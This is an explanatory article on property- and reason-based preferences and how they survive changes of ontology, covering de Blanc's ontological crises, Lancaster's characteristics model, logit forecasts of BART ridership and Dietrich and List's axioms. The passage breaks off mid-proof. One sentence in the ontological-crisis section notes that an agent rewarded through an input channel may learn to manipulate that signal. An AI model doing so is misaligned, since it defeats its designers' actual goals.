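# Property-based and reason-based preferences, and whether they survive a change in how the world is described

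## Preferences, states and changes in how the world is described

A property-based preference depends on features of the things compared, as when someone prefers one cake to another because it is healthier, or one car to another because it is safer. When those features are the person's reasons, philosophers also call the preference reason-based. In standard decision theory, the formal study of consistent choice, the theorist starts with a fixed list of possible states or outcomes and takes a ranking of them as given. As long as the list stays fixed, the two approaches differ mainly in where the ranking comes from. The difference matters more when the list changes, as it did when physicists gave up solid atoms for quantum fields. A ranking of the old items does not cover the new ones. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers hope that a ranking of features would, because the new items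 might also have features such as warmth or safety.

### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing compared with another, whereas "good" describes a thing on its own. Theorists usually take "at least as good as" as the basic relation and use it to define the others. An agent strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The basic relation is a preference order if it is complete (it ranks any two items) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z).

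Philosophers dispute whether preferences must be complete and transitive. A person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. People's preferences are also sometimes cyclic, though this can be expensive. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can keep paying a dealer indefinitely. Most of the theory still assumes both completeness and transitivity.

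A utility function represents a preference order by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 100, 7 and 0. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. To measure how much the traveller prefers one city to another, theorists use lotteries. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale from 0 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff).

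A function, in the mathematical sense used here, assigns a value to each member of its domain and to nothing else. The domain of the traveller's utility function contains three cities, and Dubrovnik is not one of them, so the function assigns it no value, not even a low one.

Decision theorists call the members of the domain alternatives, and these can be almost anything. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) mention fully described outcomes, possible worlds, bundles of goods and policy platforms. The alternatives need only exclude one another and together cover the relevant possibilities. "Having a dog" and "having a cat" don't qualify because a person can have both, and someone who claims to prefer a dog to a cat might mean several things. "A dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog" are mutually exclusive.

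A state is one way the world might be, and a state space is the full list of such ways. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat, which is seaworthy in one state and not in the other. Each choice combined with each state gives an outcome, and staying in the home town gives life as usual in both states. In the best-known version of the theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, utility attaches to outcomes, and states represent only what the agent is uncertain about. Researchers who study artificial agents often attach utility directly to the states of the agent's model of the world. Both conventions share a weakness because they depend on a list that somebody drew up in advance.

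### Properties and ontologies

A property is a feature that an alternative has or lacks. Dietrich and List give the example of being fat-free. For the dinners on a menu, the property's extension is the set of fat-free dinners, and its intension is the description that picks them out, "contains no fat".

Two properties can have the same extension but different intensions. Bealer's *Intensional entities* repeats the standard philosophical example of creatures with a heart and creatures with a kidney, which are the same animals under two different concepts. Dietrich and List give the example of an election in which the candidates aged 50 or more are exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. Suppose a voter has always favoured this group, and a 55-year-old political newcomer then enters the race. The two descriptions now apply to different people, and the voter's past choices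 cannot show whether the voter cared about age or experience. Anyone who uses properties to extend preferences to new cases will face this problem.

In computer science, an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Tom Gruber's *Ontology (Definition)* describes it as covering the objects and concepts presumed to exist in some area of interest, and the relations among them. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves, but not wood, plastic or the opponent's facial expression.

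### The warm room

An artificial agent might look after one room using a model with two states, warm and cold, and a utility function U that assigns 1 to warm and 0 to cold. Suppose its designers then install a better model, in which a state is a list of the position and velocity of every air molecule in the room. The agent can now predict draughts and slow heat leaks that it used to miss. But U is defined only for warm and cold, so the agent has no way to rank the states in the new model.

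To repair this, one can write a translation t that takes each new state s′ to one of the two old states, so that the agent can evaluate s′ by U(t(s′)). The translation uses the known relation between temperature and molecular motion, and a cut-off for "warm", say 20 °C. For a gas at rest, the relation is ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ the average of the squared speeds, T the absolute temperature and k the Boltzmann constant. The cut-off was not needed while "warm" was a basic term of the model. Somebody has to supply both the equation and the cut-off, because neither is part of U.

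Peter de Blanc named this situation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology and its goal, which refers to the states or objects of the old one, may no longer be well defined. In de Blanc's example, which also concerns temperature, an agent that regulates the heat of a region through the movement of atoms switches to a quantum model, which may contain no atoms.

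One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's inputs, such as the readings on a reward channel, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about what happens to the room. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

People face a version of the problem too. *Ontological crisis in humans*, a 2012 essay by Wei Dai, begins with a robot built to collect loose change around a house. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of household objects with shapes and colours as input. Dai suggests that human values have a similar form. They seem to apply to a model whose basic items are oneself, other people and inert matter, and in which pain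 is something like a tag attached to a person. Physics contains no such tags, but in practice people keep the everyday model and consult physics for particular predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this will keep working if minds can one day be copied or merged.

One reader who saw no crisis here replied under the essay that preferences about everyday objects already concern the real world, since some definite process leads from the world to a person's picture of it. Combining that process with the person's value judgements gives a valuation of the world itself. For the warm room, this amounts to using a thermometer as the translation t. That is a fair answer for any state in which a thermometer works normally, but it leaves open what to do about other states.

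### Relabelling, refinement and replacement

How much trouble a redescription causes depends on how the new states relate to the old.

Relabelling changes only the names of states. The agent's "warm" and "cold" become "1" and "0", and each new state matches exactly one old state. This should not change the agent's preferences, and de Blanc requires that any translation between models not depend on the labels. Human preferences do not always meet this standard. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed around 1980 that people's attitude to an option can change with its description, which is one reason Dietrich and List define properties by intension.

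Refinement splits old alternatives into finer ones. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and are each indifferent between dividing it and fighting over it. Then they notice that "dividing it" covers different arrangements. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so a division that gives each what they want is better for both than a fight, while the reverse division is worse for both. Every new alternative falls under exactly one old one, so translation back to the old list is automatic. But the old preferences do not rank the new alternatives within each old one, so the value someone assigns to "dividing the orange" does not determine their view of who should get the rind.

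Refinement of this sort is common, and an agent can even anticipate it. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) discuss people deciding whether to become parents. A new parent may discover that a property they never considered when deciding, the child's sociability, affects how much they enjoy company. Or the parent may discover a new value of a familiar property, such as a kind of tiredness that still allows a person to function. Steele and Stefánsson call the second case expansion, but they model it by splitting a catch-all possibility ("something I have not thought of"), so it can count as refinement here.

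Savage's theory in effect requires outcomes to be refined beforehand until they specify everything that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better in hot weather, for example, the outcome "I drink lemonade this weekend" must be replaced with "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Dietrich and List object that it is psychologically implausible for an agent to hold beliefs and preferences about such an enormous number of finely described alternatives.

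Replacing a model is the hard case, because the new model has different basic terms and nothing in it shows which new states correspond to which old ones. Even a small change can raise this problem. De Blanc imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places and wants to be at the right-hand end, but then learns that the corridor has five. The ends match well enough, but the two middle places of the old model do not match the three of the new one in any obvious way. De Blanc's procedure, which searches for the closest fit between two models, has to spread one new place across two old ones.

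Whether a change counts as a refinement or a replacement can depend on what the agent already accepts. Before anyone connects temperature with molecular motion, the switch from "warm" and "cold" to lists of velocities is a replacement. Once the agent accepts an equation linking the two and a cut-off between warm and cold, every list of velocities falls under one or the other, and the same switch looks like a very fine refinement. Much of the disagreement about ontological crises is about whether facts about the two models are enough to justify accepting that link, or whether doing so requires a decision about what to value.

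### What it would mean for a preference to survive

To say that a preference survives redescription could mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The old preference, together with some translation, still yields a ranking of the new alternatives.
2. That ranking agrees with the old one on familiar cases, meaning situations that the agent had already ranked and can identify in the new terms.
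3. The ranking also gives acceptable answers on cases that the old model did not distinguish or did not contain.

The first condition is easy to meet. An agent that assigns 0 to every list of molecular velocities has a complete and transitive ranking, but no longer cares whether the room is warm. Meeting the condition does at least prevent a crash like that of Dai's robot.

The second condition rules out such empty solutions, and one can check whether a solution meets it. Suppose the agent counts a room as warm whenever the average squared speed of its molecules reaches its level in still air at 20 °C (for nitrogen, a typical speed of about 510 metres per second). This rule agrees with the old judgements about every ordinary room.

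The rule fails in the third case, where all the air in the room moves in one direction at 510 metres per second. The average squared speed is the same as before, so the room counts as warm under the rule. But temperature depends on how molecules move relative to one another, and these molecules have no relative motion, so the air is a supersonic wind of extremely cold gas. No ordinary room would have exposed the mistake. A formula that subtracts the motion of the air as a whole gives the right answer here, but someone first had to notice the case and judge that "warm" was not meant to cover it.

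Another reader of *Ontological crisis in humans* pointed out that if the change-collecting robot only has to keep collecting change in its old surroundings, a great many translations will do, and further requirements may never narrow them to one. The third condition therefore needs a standard for which translations are acceptable. For a person, the natural standard is what that person would endorse on reflection. For an artificial agent, it is more likely to be what the designers wanted, and they may not have thought about the new cases either.

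Several bodies of work offer alternatives to a bare ranking of states. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that consumers value goods for their measurable characteristics, so a new product can be compared with old ones by the characteristics it supplies. Dietrich and List hold that an agent has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, which they call the weighing relation. This ranking, together with the properties the agent has in focus, determines the agent's preferences over alternatives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached value to propositions at any level of detail. London and Mohseni adopt his framework because it lets an agent split a coarse proposition without first describing complete worlds. Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, look for features that different models of the same world must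 share under stated conditions. They hope that values tied to those features would have a counterpart in a new model. A view opposed to all of these holds that comparing models is not enough, and that someone must still judge which of the new things deserve the value that the old ones had.

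## Lancaster's characteristics model and forecasts for new products

Firms and transport planners often have to predict demand for something nobody has used yet. A utility function defined over n existing goods assigns no value to good n + 1, just as the traveller's assigned none to Dubrovnik. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides on such forecasts, observes that the forecaster first needs a common basis for comparing the new good with the old ones.

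Kelvin Lancaster proposed characteristics as that basis. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted in a 1976 collection), he complained that the traditional theory was almost no help when a new good arrived. An economist who knew a consumer's preferences over n goods had to discard them and start again with n + 1, even if the consumer's tastes had not changed.

### Goods as bundles of characteristics

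In Lancaster's model, goods supply characteristics in fixed proportions, and people have preferences over the characteristics. Most goods supply more than one characteristic. A meal, for example, has both nutritional and aesthetic characteristics. Different goods can also supply the same characteristic.

In the simplest version, x lists the quantities of goods that the consumer buys and z lists the amounts of the characteristics that result. The two are linked by z = Bx, where B is a table whose entry bᵢⱼ is the amount of characteristic i in one unit of good j. Utility, U(z), depends only on the characteristics. The consumer chooses x to make it as large as possible, subject to the budget constraint p·x ≤ M, where p lists the prices and M is income. Lancaster treated B as a technical fact, so the amount of sweetness in an orange is the same for everyone, even though people may differ in how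 much they want it.

Suppose there are two characteristics and two goods. A dollar spent on good 1 gives 1 unit of the first characteristic and 3 of the second, written (1, 3), and a dollar spent on good 2 gives (3, 1). The consumer has $10 and the utility function U = z₁·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of the two characteristics. Good 1 alone gives (10, 30), a utility of 300, and good 2 alone does equally well. An even split gives (20, 20), a utility of 400. This is the best split, because every way of spending the $10 yields 40 units in total, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

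Suppose a third good now goes on sale. If it gives (2.5, 2.5) per dollar, $10 buys (25, 25), a utility of 625, and the consumer switches to it entirely. If it gives only (1.8, 1.8), $10 buys (18, 18), a utility of 324, and the consumer ignores it. The break-even point is 2 units of each characteristic per dollar. A manufacturer whose product contains 9 units of each can therefore predict, without asking this consumer about the product, that they will buy it at $3.60 and refuse it at $5, with a break-even price of $4.50.

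It is easier to predict that people will refuse a new good than that they will buy it. An even split between the old goods gives more of both characteristics than the (1.8, 1.8) good, so nobody who wants more of each will buy it. Demand for the (2.5, 2.5) good depends on tastes. Someone who cares only about the second characteristic will stay with good 1, which gives them 30 units of it, compared with 25 from the new good.

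A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model*, has a similar example with apples. A Red Delicious has 2 units of sweetness and 1 of crispness, a Golden Delicious has 1 of sweetness and 2 of crispness, and each costs $6. A new Fuji apple has 2 units of each. At $10 no one buys it, since a mixture of the old apples provides the same characteristics for less. At $7 people who like a balance buy it, while those who want only sweetness keep buying Red Delicious.

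### A new column and a new row

A new good adds a column to B but leaves the rows unchanged, so a utility function defined on the characteristics still applies. But a new characteristic adds a row, and U(z₁, z₂) has no argument for that characteristic.

Suppose each dollar's worth of the (2.5, 2.5) good also has one unit of an odd smell, s, and the two old goods have none. One consumer has the utility function z₁z₂ − 10s and another has z₁z₂ − 30s. They rank all baskets of old goods the same way, because s is zero in every one. The first consumer will spend the whole $10 on the new good, for a utility of 525, while the second would get only 325 that way and will buy none. We could not tell them apart from any record of their past purchases, and many other rankings of bundles described by all three characteristics fit those purchases just as well.

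People can also fail to notice a characteristic because every existing good has the same amount of it. Before electronic readers existed, few people would have listed "needs no charging" among the attractions of a paper book.

Even a new column can require forecasts about untested preferences if the good contains far more of some characteristic than any earlier good did. Economists estimate U from baskets that people could afford and extrapolate its shape beyond them.

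### Estimating the model

In a real market, the economist must find both B and U. *Gorman-Lancaster Approach to Estimating Demand for New Good*, a set of lecture slides that also credits earlier work by W. M. Gorman, describes how to do this. The economist records what people buy and what the goods contain, which fixes B, and then estimates preferences over characteristics. These preferences must vary from person to person, because people who look identical in the data still buy different things. If U = z₁^α · z₂^(1−α), for instance, α sets the balance a person wants between the two characteristics (the consumer in the worked example has α = ½), and the economist estimates how α is distributed across the population. Finally, the economist describes the new good by its characteristics and works out who would buy it.

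Prices provide some of the necessary information. Triplett (1976), in *Consumer Demand and Characteristics of Consumption Goods*, imagines grocers who sell only ready-filled carts, each with a single price. By comparing the prices and contents of many carts, a shopper could work out what the flour and the coffee cost separately. Economists do the same for cars or houses with a hedonic regression, which relates a product's price to its characteristics. The regression gives each characteristic an implicit price and shows which of the recorded characteristics help explain what people pay.

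Triplett warns against reading these implicit prices as a description of any one consumer's preferences. They correspond to the budget constraint, the terms on which the market lets people trade one characteristic for another. To predict who will buy a new car, the economist still needs U. The method also cannot detect a characteristic that nobody recorded. Gradoz (2024) points out in *The Nomenclature Assumption in Demand Theory* that Lancaster's approach takes its list of characteristics as given.

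### Dutch vegetables

Lancaster's model did poorly in its first full test on combinations of products, Wierenga's *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (1984). In May 1978, a market research agency gave 300 Dutch housewives an imaginary 15 guilders each to buy a week's vegetables for a family of four, choosing from fifteen kinds. Wierenga developed the model on half of the respondents and checked it on the other half, with nearly the same results.

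The respondents' ratings and groupings of the vegetables produced three shared characteristics. Wierenga called them distinction (roughly, how festive and expensive a vegetable seemed), energy, and micro-components (vitamins and iron). Each respondent's own liking for the taste was a fourth characteristic. Wierenga then used pairwise comparisons of single vegetables to estimate a utility function for each respondent. These functions reproduced the respondents' rankings of single vegetables well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

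They did much worse on the baskets. If utility rises in proportion to each characteristic, one vegetable always gives the most utility per guilder, so the model predicts that the shopper will buy only that vegetable all week. A version in which people could have too much of a characteristic predicted an average of 1.96 kinds, but the respondents bought 8.49. That is more than twice the number of characteristics, although the standard model implies that nobody needs more kinds of goods than there are characteristics.

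Shoppers also bought vegetables that were bad value under the model. Cucumber offered less of every shared characteristic for the money than eleven of the other fourteen vegetables did, yet 114 of 150 respondents bought it. No single vegetable beat asparagus in this way, but only 20 respondents bought it.

The estimated preferences did contain some information. Wierenga used each person's utility function to compare that person's basket with the 149 baskets the others had chosen. With the simpler utility function, an average of 51.5 of those baskets scored higher than the person's own, compared with the 74.5 expected by chance. But adding a term that rewarded variety for its own sake improved the predictions far more than any refinement of the characteristics. In the best version, variety had a weight of 0.75 and characteristics only 0.25. Wierenga had chosen these weights to match the number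 of kinds that people bought, so that match is little evidence for the model, but the predicted quantities also moved closer to the real ones.

An even simpler rule did better. It assumed that each shopper spent equal amounts on every vegetable whose taste she liked, and it ignored distinction, energy and vitamins. Its predicted quantities had a correlation of 0.45 with actual quantities, compared with 0.42 for the best version of Lancaster's model and 0.35 for the standard one.

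Wierenga suggests that the problem may lie partly in the measurements, because the scales for the perceived characteristics had no natural zero. But repeating the analysis with measured iron, vitamin A and protein gave no improvement. Wierenga also suggests that a shopper who varies her vegetables can expect vitamins to average out over the week, and so need not think about them each day. Variety is a property of the whole basket rather than of any vegetable in it. Lancaster had allowed for goods that have characteristics in combination which they lack separately, but the simple equation z = Bx leaves this out. A ranking of properties that fitted single items well therefore failed on combinations of the same items, even though no new good had been introduced.

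The test also casts doubt on the idea that everyone sees the same B. Respondents rated vitamin C the most important nutrient but had almost no idea which vegetables contained it. They tended to think that vegetables rich in vitamin C were also rich in iron (a correlation of 0.80), but the actual correlation was slightly negative (−0.29). A forecaster who used laboratory values would therefore describe the vegetables differently from how shoppers saw them.

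### Forecasting a railway

Wierenga expected characteristics to matter more when a person makes a single choice and cannot balance it against others. Travel to work is such a choice, since a commuter usually takes either the car or the train. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes how such choices led to a different kind of model and to a famous forecast.

Around 1970, transport planners relied on gravity models, which divided a city into zones and treated the traffic between two zones as proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time, like the attraction between two masses. Planners could not easily use such a model to predict what would happen if the city built a railway. Daniel McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers instead, who compare the available modes of transport by attributes such as cost, waiting time and the walk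 to the stop.

In this approach, a traveller's utility from mode j is Vⱼ + εⱼ. The first part, Vⱼ, is a weighted sum of the mode's measured attributes, and εⱼ is a random term for everything the researcher did not measure. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability that the traveller chooses mode j is

Pⱼ = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

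In the logit model, the researcher finds the weights that best fit people's choices among existing modes of transport. The researcher then adds a new mode by entering its attributes, which in Lancaster's terms means adding another column.

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco, offered a test. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before they had the new service to choose, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. These are the shares of journeys to work that McFadden reports:

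| Mode | Predicted | Actual | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

The official forecast had been that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The forecast of BART's total ridership was also too high. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), it was 258,500 riders for 1975, and the actual number was 131,400.

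The prediction for BART was almost exact, but those in the other rows were less accurate. Overall, the model assigned at least 4 in every 100 commuters to the wrong mode. McFadden admits that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated bus use once BART was running. Walking was already on the list of attributes, so the error was in the weight the model gave it. The close match for BART must be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

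Even so, this was a real forecast of a new alternative, and it clearly beat the official one. It is less clear how often such forecasts succeed. ACCESS Magazine notes that few later forecasts for other American rail systems came close to the actual numbers, but it also criticizes the forecasters for producing inflated projections when McFadden's models were available. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about the method. McFadden adds that researchers have since improved forecasts for unfamiliar products by asking people to make carefully described hypothetical choices, which shows how they perceive the product as well as what they want from it.

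### The red bus and the blue bus

The simple logit model is flawed because its predictions can change when one item on the list is redescribed as two. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. In the logit model, the car and the bus must then have the same V. The bus company repaints half its fleet blue and changes nothing else. If the modeller now lists "red bus" and "blue bus" separately, all three alternatives have the same V, so the formula gives each a third. Predicted car use falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible forecast would leave the car at 50% and give each bus 25%.

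This result follows from the formula because the ratio of any two shares, such as P(car)/P(red bus) = exp(V(car) − V(red bus)), does not depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a similar objection in 1960, using two recordings of one Beethoven symphony instead of buses.

The random term causes the trouble. The model gives every item on the list its own independent ε, so listing the bus twice gives bus travel two chances of a high draw. This makes no sense for identical buses, since the blue one has whatever a commuter likes about the red one. Measuring more attributes does not remove the problem by itself, because the two buses still have the same V and separate random terms. The modeller also has to let similar alternatives share part of their unmeasured appeal.

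One way to do so is to use the nested logit model, which groups the two buses together. Its parameter λ is 1 when the buses' random terms are independent and approaches 0 as they become identical. If V is the same for all three options, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is 33% at λ = 1, about 41% at λ = 0.5, and approaches 50% as λ goes to 0.

Another repair, called the random-coefficients or mixed logit model, lets people differ in how much they care about an attribute. Suppose half the commuters value privacy so much that they would choose the car over a single bus 95% of the time, while the other half care so little that they would choose the bus 95% of the time. Overall, the car and the bus again have 50% each. When the blue bus is added, the logit formula applied within each group gives the car 90.5% of the first group and 2.6% of the second, or 46.5% overall. The blue bus now takes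 most of its riders from the red bus, because people who tolerate one bus tend to tolerate the other. The model still wrongly predicts that a few drivers will switch to the bus, but far fewer than before.

In both cases the modeller, not the formula, has decided that privacy counts towards similarity and colour does not. Data can help check that choice. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2003), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, used data on car buyers' second choices, what they would have bought if their chosen model had been unavailable. If most buyers of one small car name another small car, size evidently helps make cars close substitutes. Berry and colleagues obtained good estimates of substitution patterns this way and used them to predict the effects of later changes in the car industry.

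### Characteristics that nobody measured

Buyers usually know things about a product that the researcher does not, such as whether a car is stylish or has a good reputation. Modern demand models therefore add a term, usually written ξⱼ, for the unmeasured quality of product j. Unlike ε, which varies from buyer to buyer, ξⱼ is the same for all of them. Omitting it distorts the estimates because, for example, stylish cars tend to cost more and still sell well, so a model that leaves out style may understate how much high prices deter buyers.

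For products already on sale, researchers can infer ξ from market shares. If two cars have the same price and measured characteristics, but one has 20% of the market and the other has 10%, then in a simple logit model the first car's ξ is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bajari and Benkard, in *Demand Estimation With Heterogeneous Consumers and Unobserved Product Characteristics*, use prices instead. If two computers match on every measured characteristic and both sell, the more expensive one presumably has more of something else buyers want.

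Neither method works for a product that has no sales and no market price. The forecaster has to assume a value for its ξ, perhaps the average for similar products, and this assumption can change the forecast substantially. Suppose the measured characteristics of a new car imply a 10% share when ξ is zero. If its unmeasured quality is higher by 0.69, the forecast becomes 18%, and if it is lower by the same amount, 5%. An error of 0.69 is as large as the gap between the two cars above, which had the same measured characteristics.

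Some economists now try to infer the missing characteristics from material that exists before the first sale. In 2025, Giovanni Compiani, Ilya Morozov and Stephan Seiler did this with product images and written descriptions. They used pre-trained neural networks to turn each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. These numbers replaced ordinary characteristics in a random-coefficients model. In a choice experiment, the method predicted people's second choices better than models based on standard attributes. It can also be used where nobody has compiled a table of attributes, or where a product's appearance is hard to record in one.

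In work published the same year, Lorenzo Magnolfi, Jonathon McClure and Alan Sorensen asked people in an online survey which of two breakfast cereals was more similar to a third. They used the answers to compute a map in which cereals that people judged similar lay close together. Positions on the map can replace measured characteristics in a demand model. For cereals, this gave more plausible patterns of substitution and a better fit.

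With either method, a forecaster can place a new product among the old ones once there is a picture or description of it, or once people can compare it with familiar products. The positions capture some of what was previously left in ξ. But the weights that turn positions into demand still come from choices among old products. If a new cereal differs from all of them in a way buyers have never had reason to care about, the method will still give it a position and a predicted share, just as the earlier utility function gave the smelly good a value of 625 when the smell was left out.

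## Dietrich and List's reason-based theory of preference

In Lancaster's model, and in the transport models that came after it, people take account of every characteristic on the economist's list each time they choose. Franz Dietrich and Christian List start from the observation that people attend to only some features of a thing, and not always the same ones. After an attack of gallstones, a person may begin to judge food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich, though the food itself has not changed. Dietrich and List published their theory of such changes in two papers in 2013, one in a game theory journal and one in a philosophy journal.

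The idea that people prefer things for their properties predates Dietrich and List. In a 1963 book on the logic of preference, Georg Henrik von Wright separated extrinsic preferences, which rest on reasons, from intrinsic ones, which do not. Philip Pettit discussed in 1991 how preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives. In 2009 Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu proposed that a person puts properties in order of priority, compares alternatives on the most important one, and moves down the list only to break ties. On their account, preferences change only when the order of priority changes. Dietrich and List instead keep the ranking of properties fixed and explain changes in preference by changes in which properties the agent attends to.

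### The parts of the theory

The theory starts with a set X of alternatives and a set P of properties that could matter to the agent. The properties the agent focuses on at a given moment are called salient, and they make up the agent's motivational state, M. For an alternative x, M(x) is the set of salient properties that x has. For example, if a car buyer thinks only about whether a car is cheap and whether it is safe, then M is {cheap, safe}, and M(x) for a cheap, fast, unsafe car is {cheap}.

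The remaining part is the weighing relation, written ≥. It ranks combinations of properties, not alternatives, and it yields the agent's preferences by one rule:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

The agent weakly prefers x to y when the weighing relation ranks x's combination of salient properties at least as high as y's. A property can count against an option, since the relation may rank {poisonous} below the empty combination.

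The motivational state M can change but the weighing relation ≥ does not, so the agent has a family of preference orders, one for each possible M, and holds one at a time. Dietrich and List call the family property-based if a single weighing relation generates every order in it.

Dietrich and List's philosophical paper *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) treats the salient properties as the agent's motivating reasons and writes them as propositions, such as "health care is available to everyone". A normative reason, by contrast, is one that ought to matter to the agent, whether or not it does. For example, the danger to other people is a normative reason not to drive recklessly, even for a driver who doesn't care about it.

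Dietrich and List leave open what makes a property salient. It may be enough that the agent can tell which alternatives have it. Nobody's preferences depend on whether the number of grains of sand is even, because nobody divides up the world that way. Perhaps the agent must also understand what the property involves. A politician can know that a policy leads to war without understanding what a war is like. Or a property may be salient simply because the agent is attending to it. Some properties may also stop others from being salient, as Richard Titmuss suggested in 1970 after comparing unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States. A donor who thinks about the money may stop thinking about the good that the donation does.

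### Four cakes

Dietrich and List illustrate the theory with four cakes: one sweet and healthy, one healthy but not sweet, one sweet but unhealthy, and one that is neither. The only properties that can become salient are S (the cake is sweet) and H (the cake is healthy), so there are four motivational states. Suppose the agent's weighing relation is

{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅,

where ∅ is the combination with no properties in it. The table gives M(x) for each cake in each state, followed by the cake's place in the resulting ranking.

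| Salient properties | Sweet and healthy | Healthy only | Sweet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | {S, H}, first | {H}, second | {S}, third | ∅, last |
| S | {S}, joint first | ∅, joint last | {S}, joint first | ∅, joint last |
| H | {H}, joint first | {H}, joint first | ∅, joint last | ∅, joint last |
| None | ∅, tied | ∅, tied | ∅, tied | ∅, tied |

An agent who considers both properties prefers the healthy-only cake to the sweet-only one. If the agent stops considering health, the healthy-only cake has no remaining property in its favor, so the agent prefers the sweet-only cake. The preference reverses even though the cakes and the weighing relation stay the same.

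### Three axioms

A critic could call this definition arbitrary. Dietrich and List answer by deriving it from simpler conditions on how preferences vary with salience.

Under **Axiom 1**, the agent is indifferent between two alternatives that have the same salient properties. Formally, if M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ y in state M.

**Axiom 2** applies when further properties become salient, so that M grows to a larger set M′. If neither x nor y has any of the added properties, the preference between them stays the same: x ≽ y in state M if and only if x ≽ y in state M′. For example, when sweetness becomes salient, the agent's preference between two cakes that are not sweet should not change.

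**Axiom 3** is stronger because it also requires the preference to stay the same when x and y both have an added property. Only an added property that one has and the other lacks can change the preference, so the agent cannot change their mind about two sweet cakes either.

Dietrich and List defend Axiom 2 in general but not Axiom 3, because the effect of one property can depend on another. For example, someone might normally like cakes to be healthy but think a sweet cake should be an indulgence. Their weighing relation might be {S} > {S, H} > {H} > ∅. With only health in mind, they prefer a sweet healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. When sweetness also becomes salient, the preference reverses even though both cakes are sweet, which violates Axiom 3 but not Axiom 2.

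Dietrich and List also discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then the thought of Bordeaux wine with dinner becomes salient, puts the diner in a more sophisticated frame of mind, and reverses the preference, though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, "the food is sophisticated", which the vegan restaurant has, must have become salient along with the wine.

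This reply is believable for the diner, but a theorist could give it for almost any violation. Dietrich and List (2011) describe two ways to read a similar pair of axioms in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, a forerunner of the theory. The axioms can be psychological claims, which are testable with independent evidence of what is salient, or they can be rules for describing an agent correctly, so that a violation shows only that the theorist has drawn up the wrong list. On the second reading, the reply about the diner is correct, but we learn nothing about diners from it.

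### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that the set of possible motivational states is intersection-closed, meaning that whenever M₁ and M₂ are possible, so is the state in which the agent focuses only on the properties common to both.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the set of possible states is intersection-closed. Then an agent's family of preference orders satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if it is property-based.

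One direction is easy to prove. If a weighing relation generates the preferences, two alternatives with the same salient properties must tie, as Axiom 1 requires. Adding salient properties that neither alternative has does not change M(x) or M(y), so it cannot change the comparison, as Axiom 2 requires.

For the other direction, Dietrich and List have to build a weighing relation out of the preferences. To compare two combinations, A and B, they look for a state M and two alternatives x and y such that M(x) = A and M(y) = B, and rank A against B as the agent ranks x against y in that state. The danger is that a different state M′, with different alternatives x′ and y′ that also show up as A and B, might give the opposite answer. The proof rules this out in three steps:

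1. Consider the state made up of the properties that M and M′ share, which is possible by assumption. Every property in A and B belongs to both M and M′, so in this smaller state x and x′ still show up as A, and y and y′ as B.
2. Going from the smaller state up to M adds no property that x or y has. By Axiom 2, the agent ranks x against y the same way in both. The same holds for x′ and y′ in the smaller state and M′.
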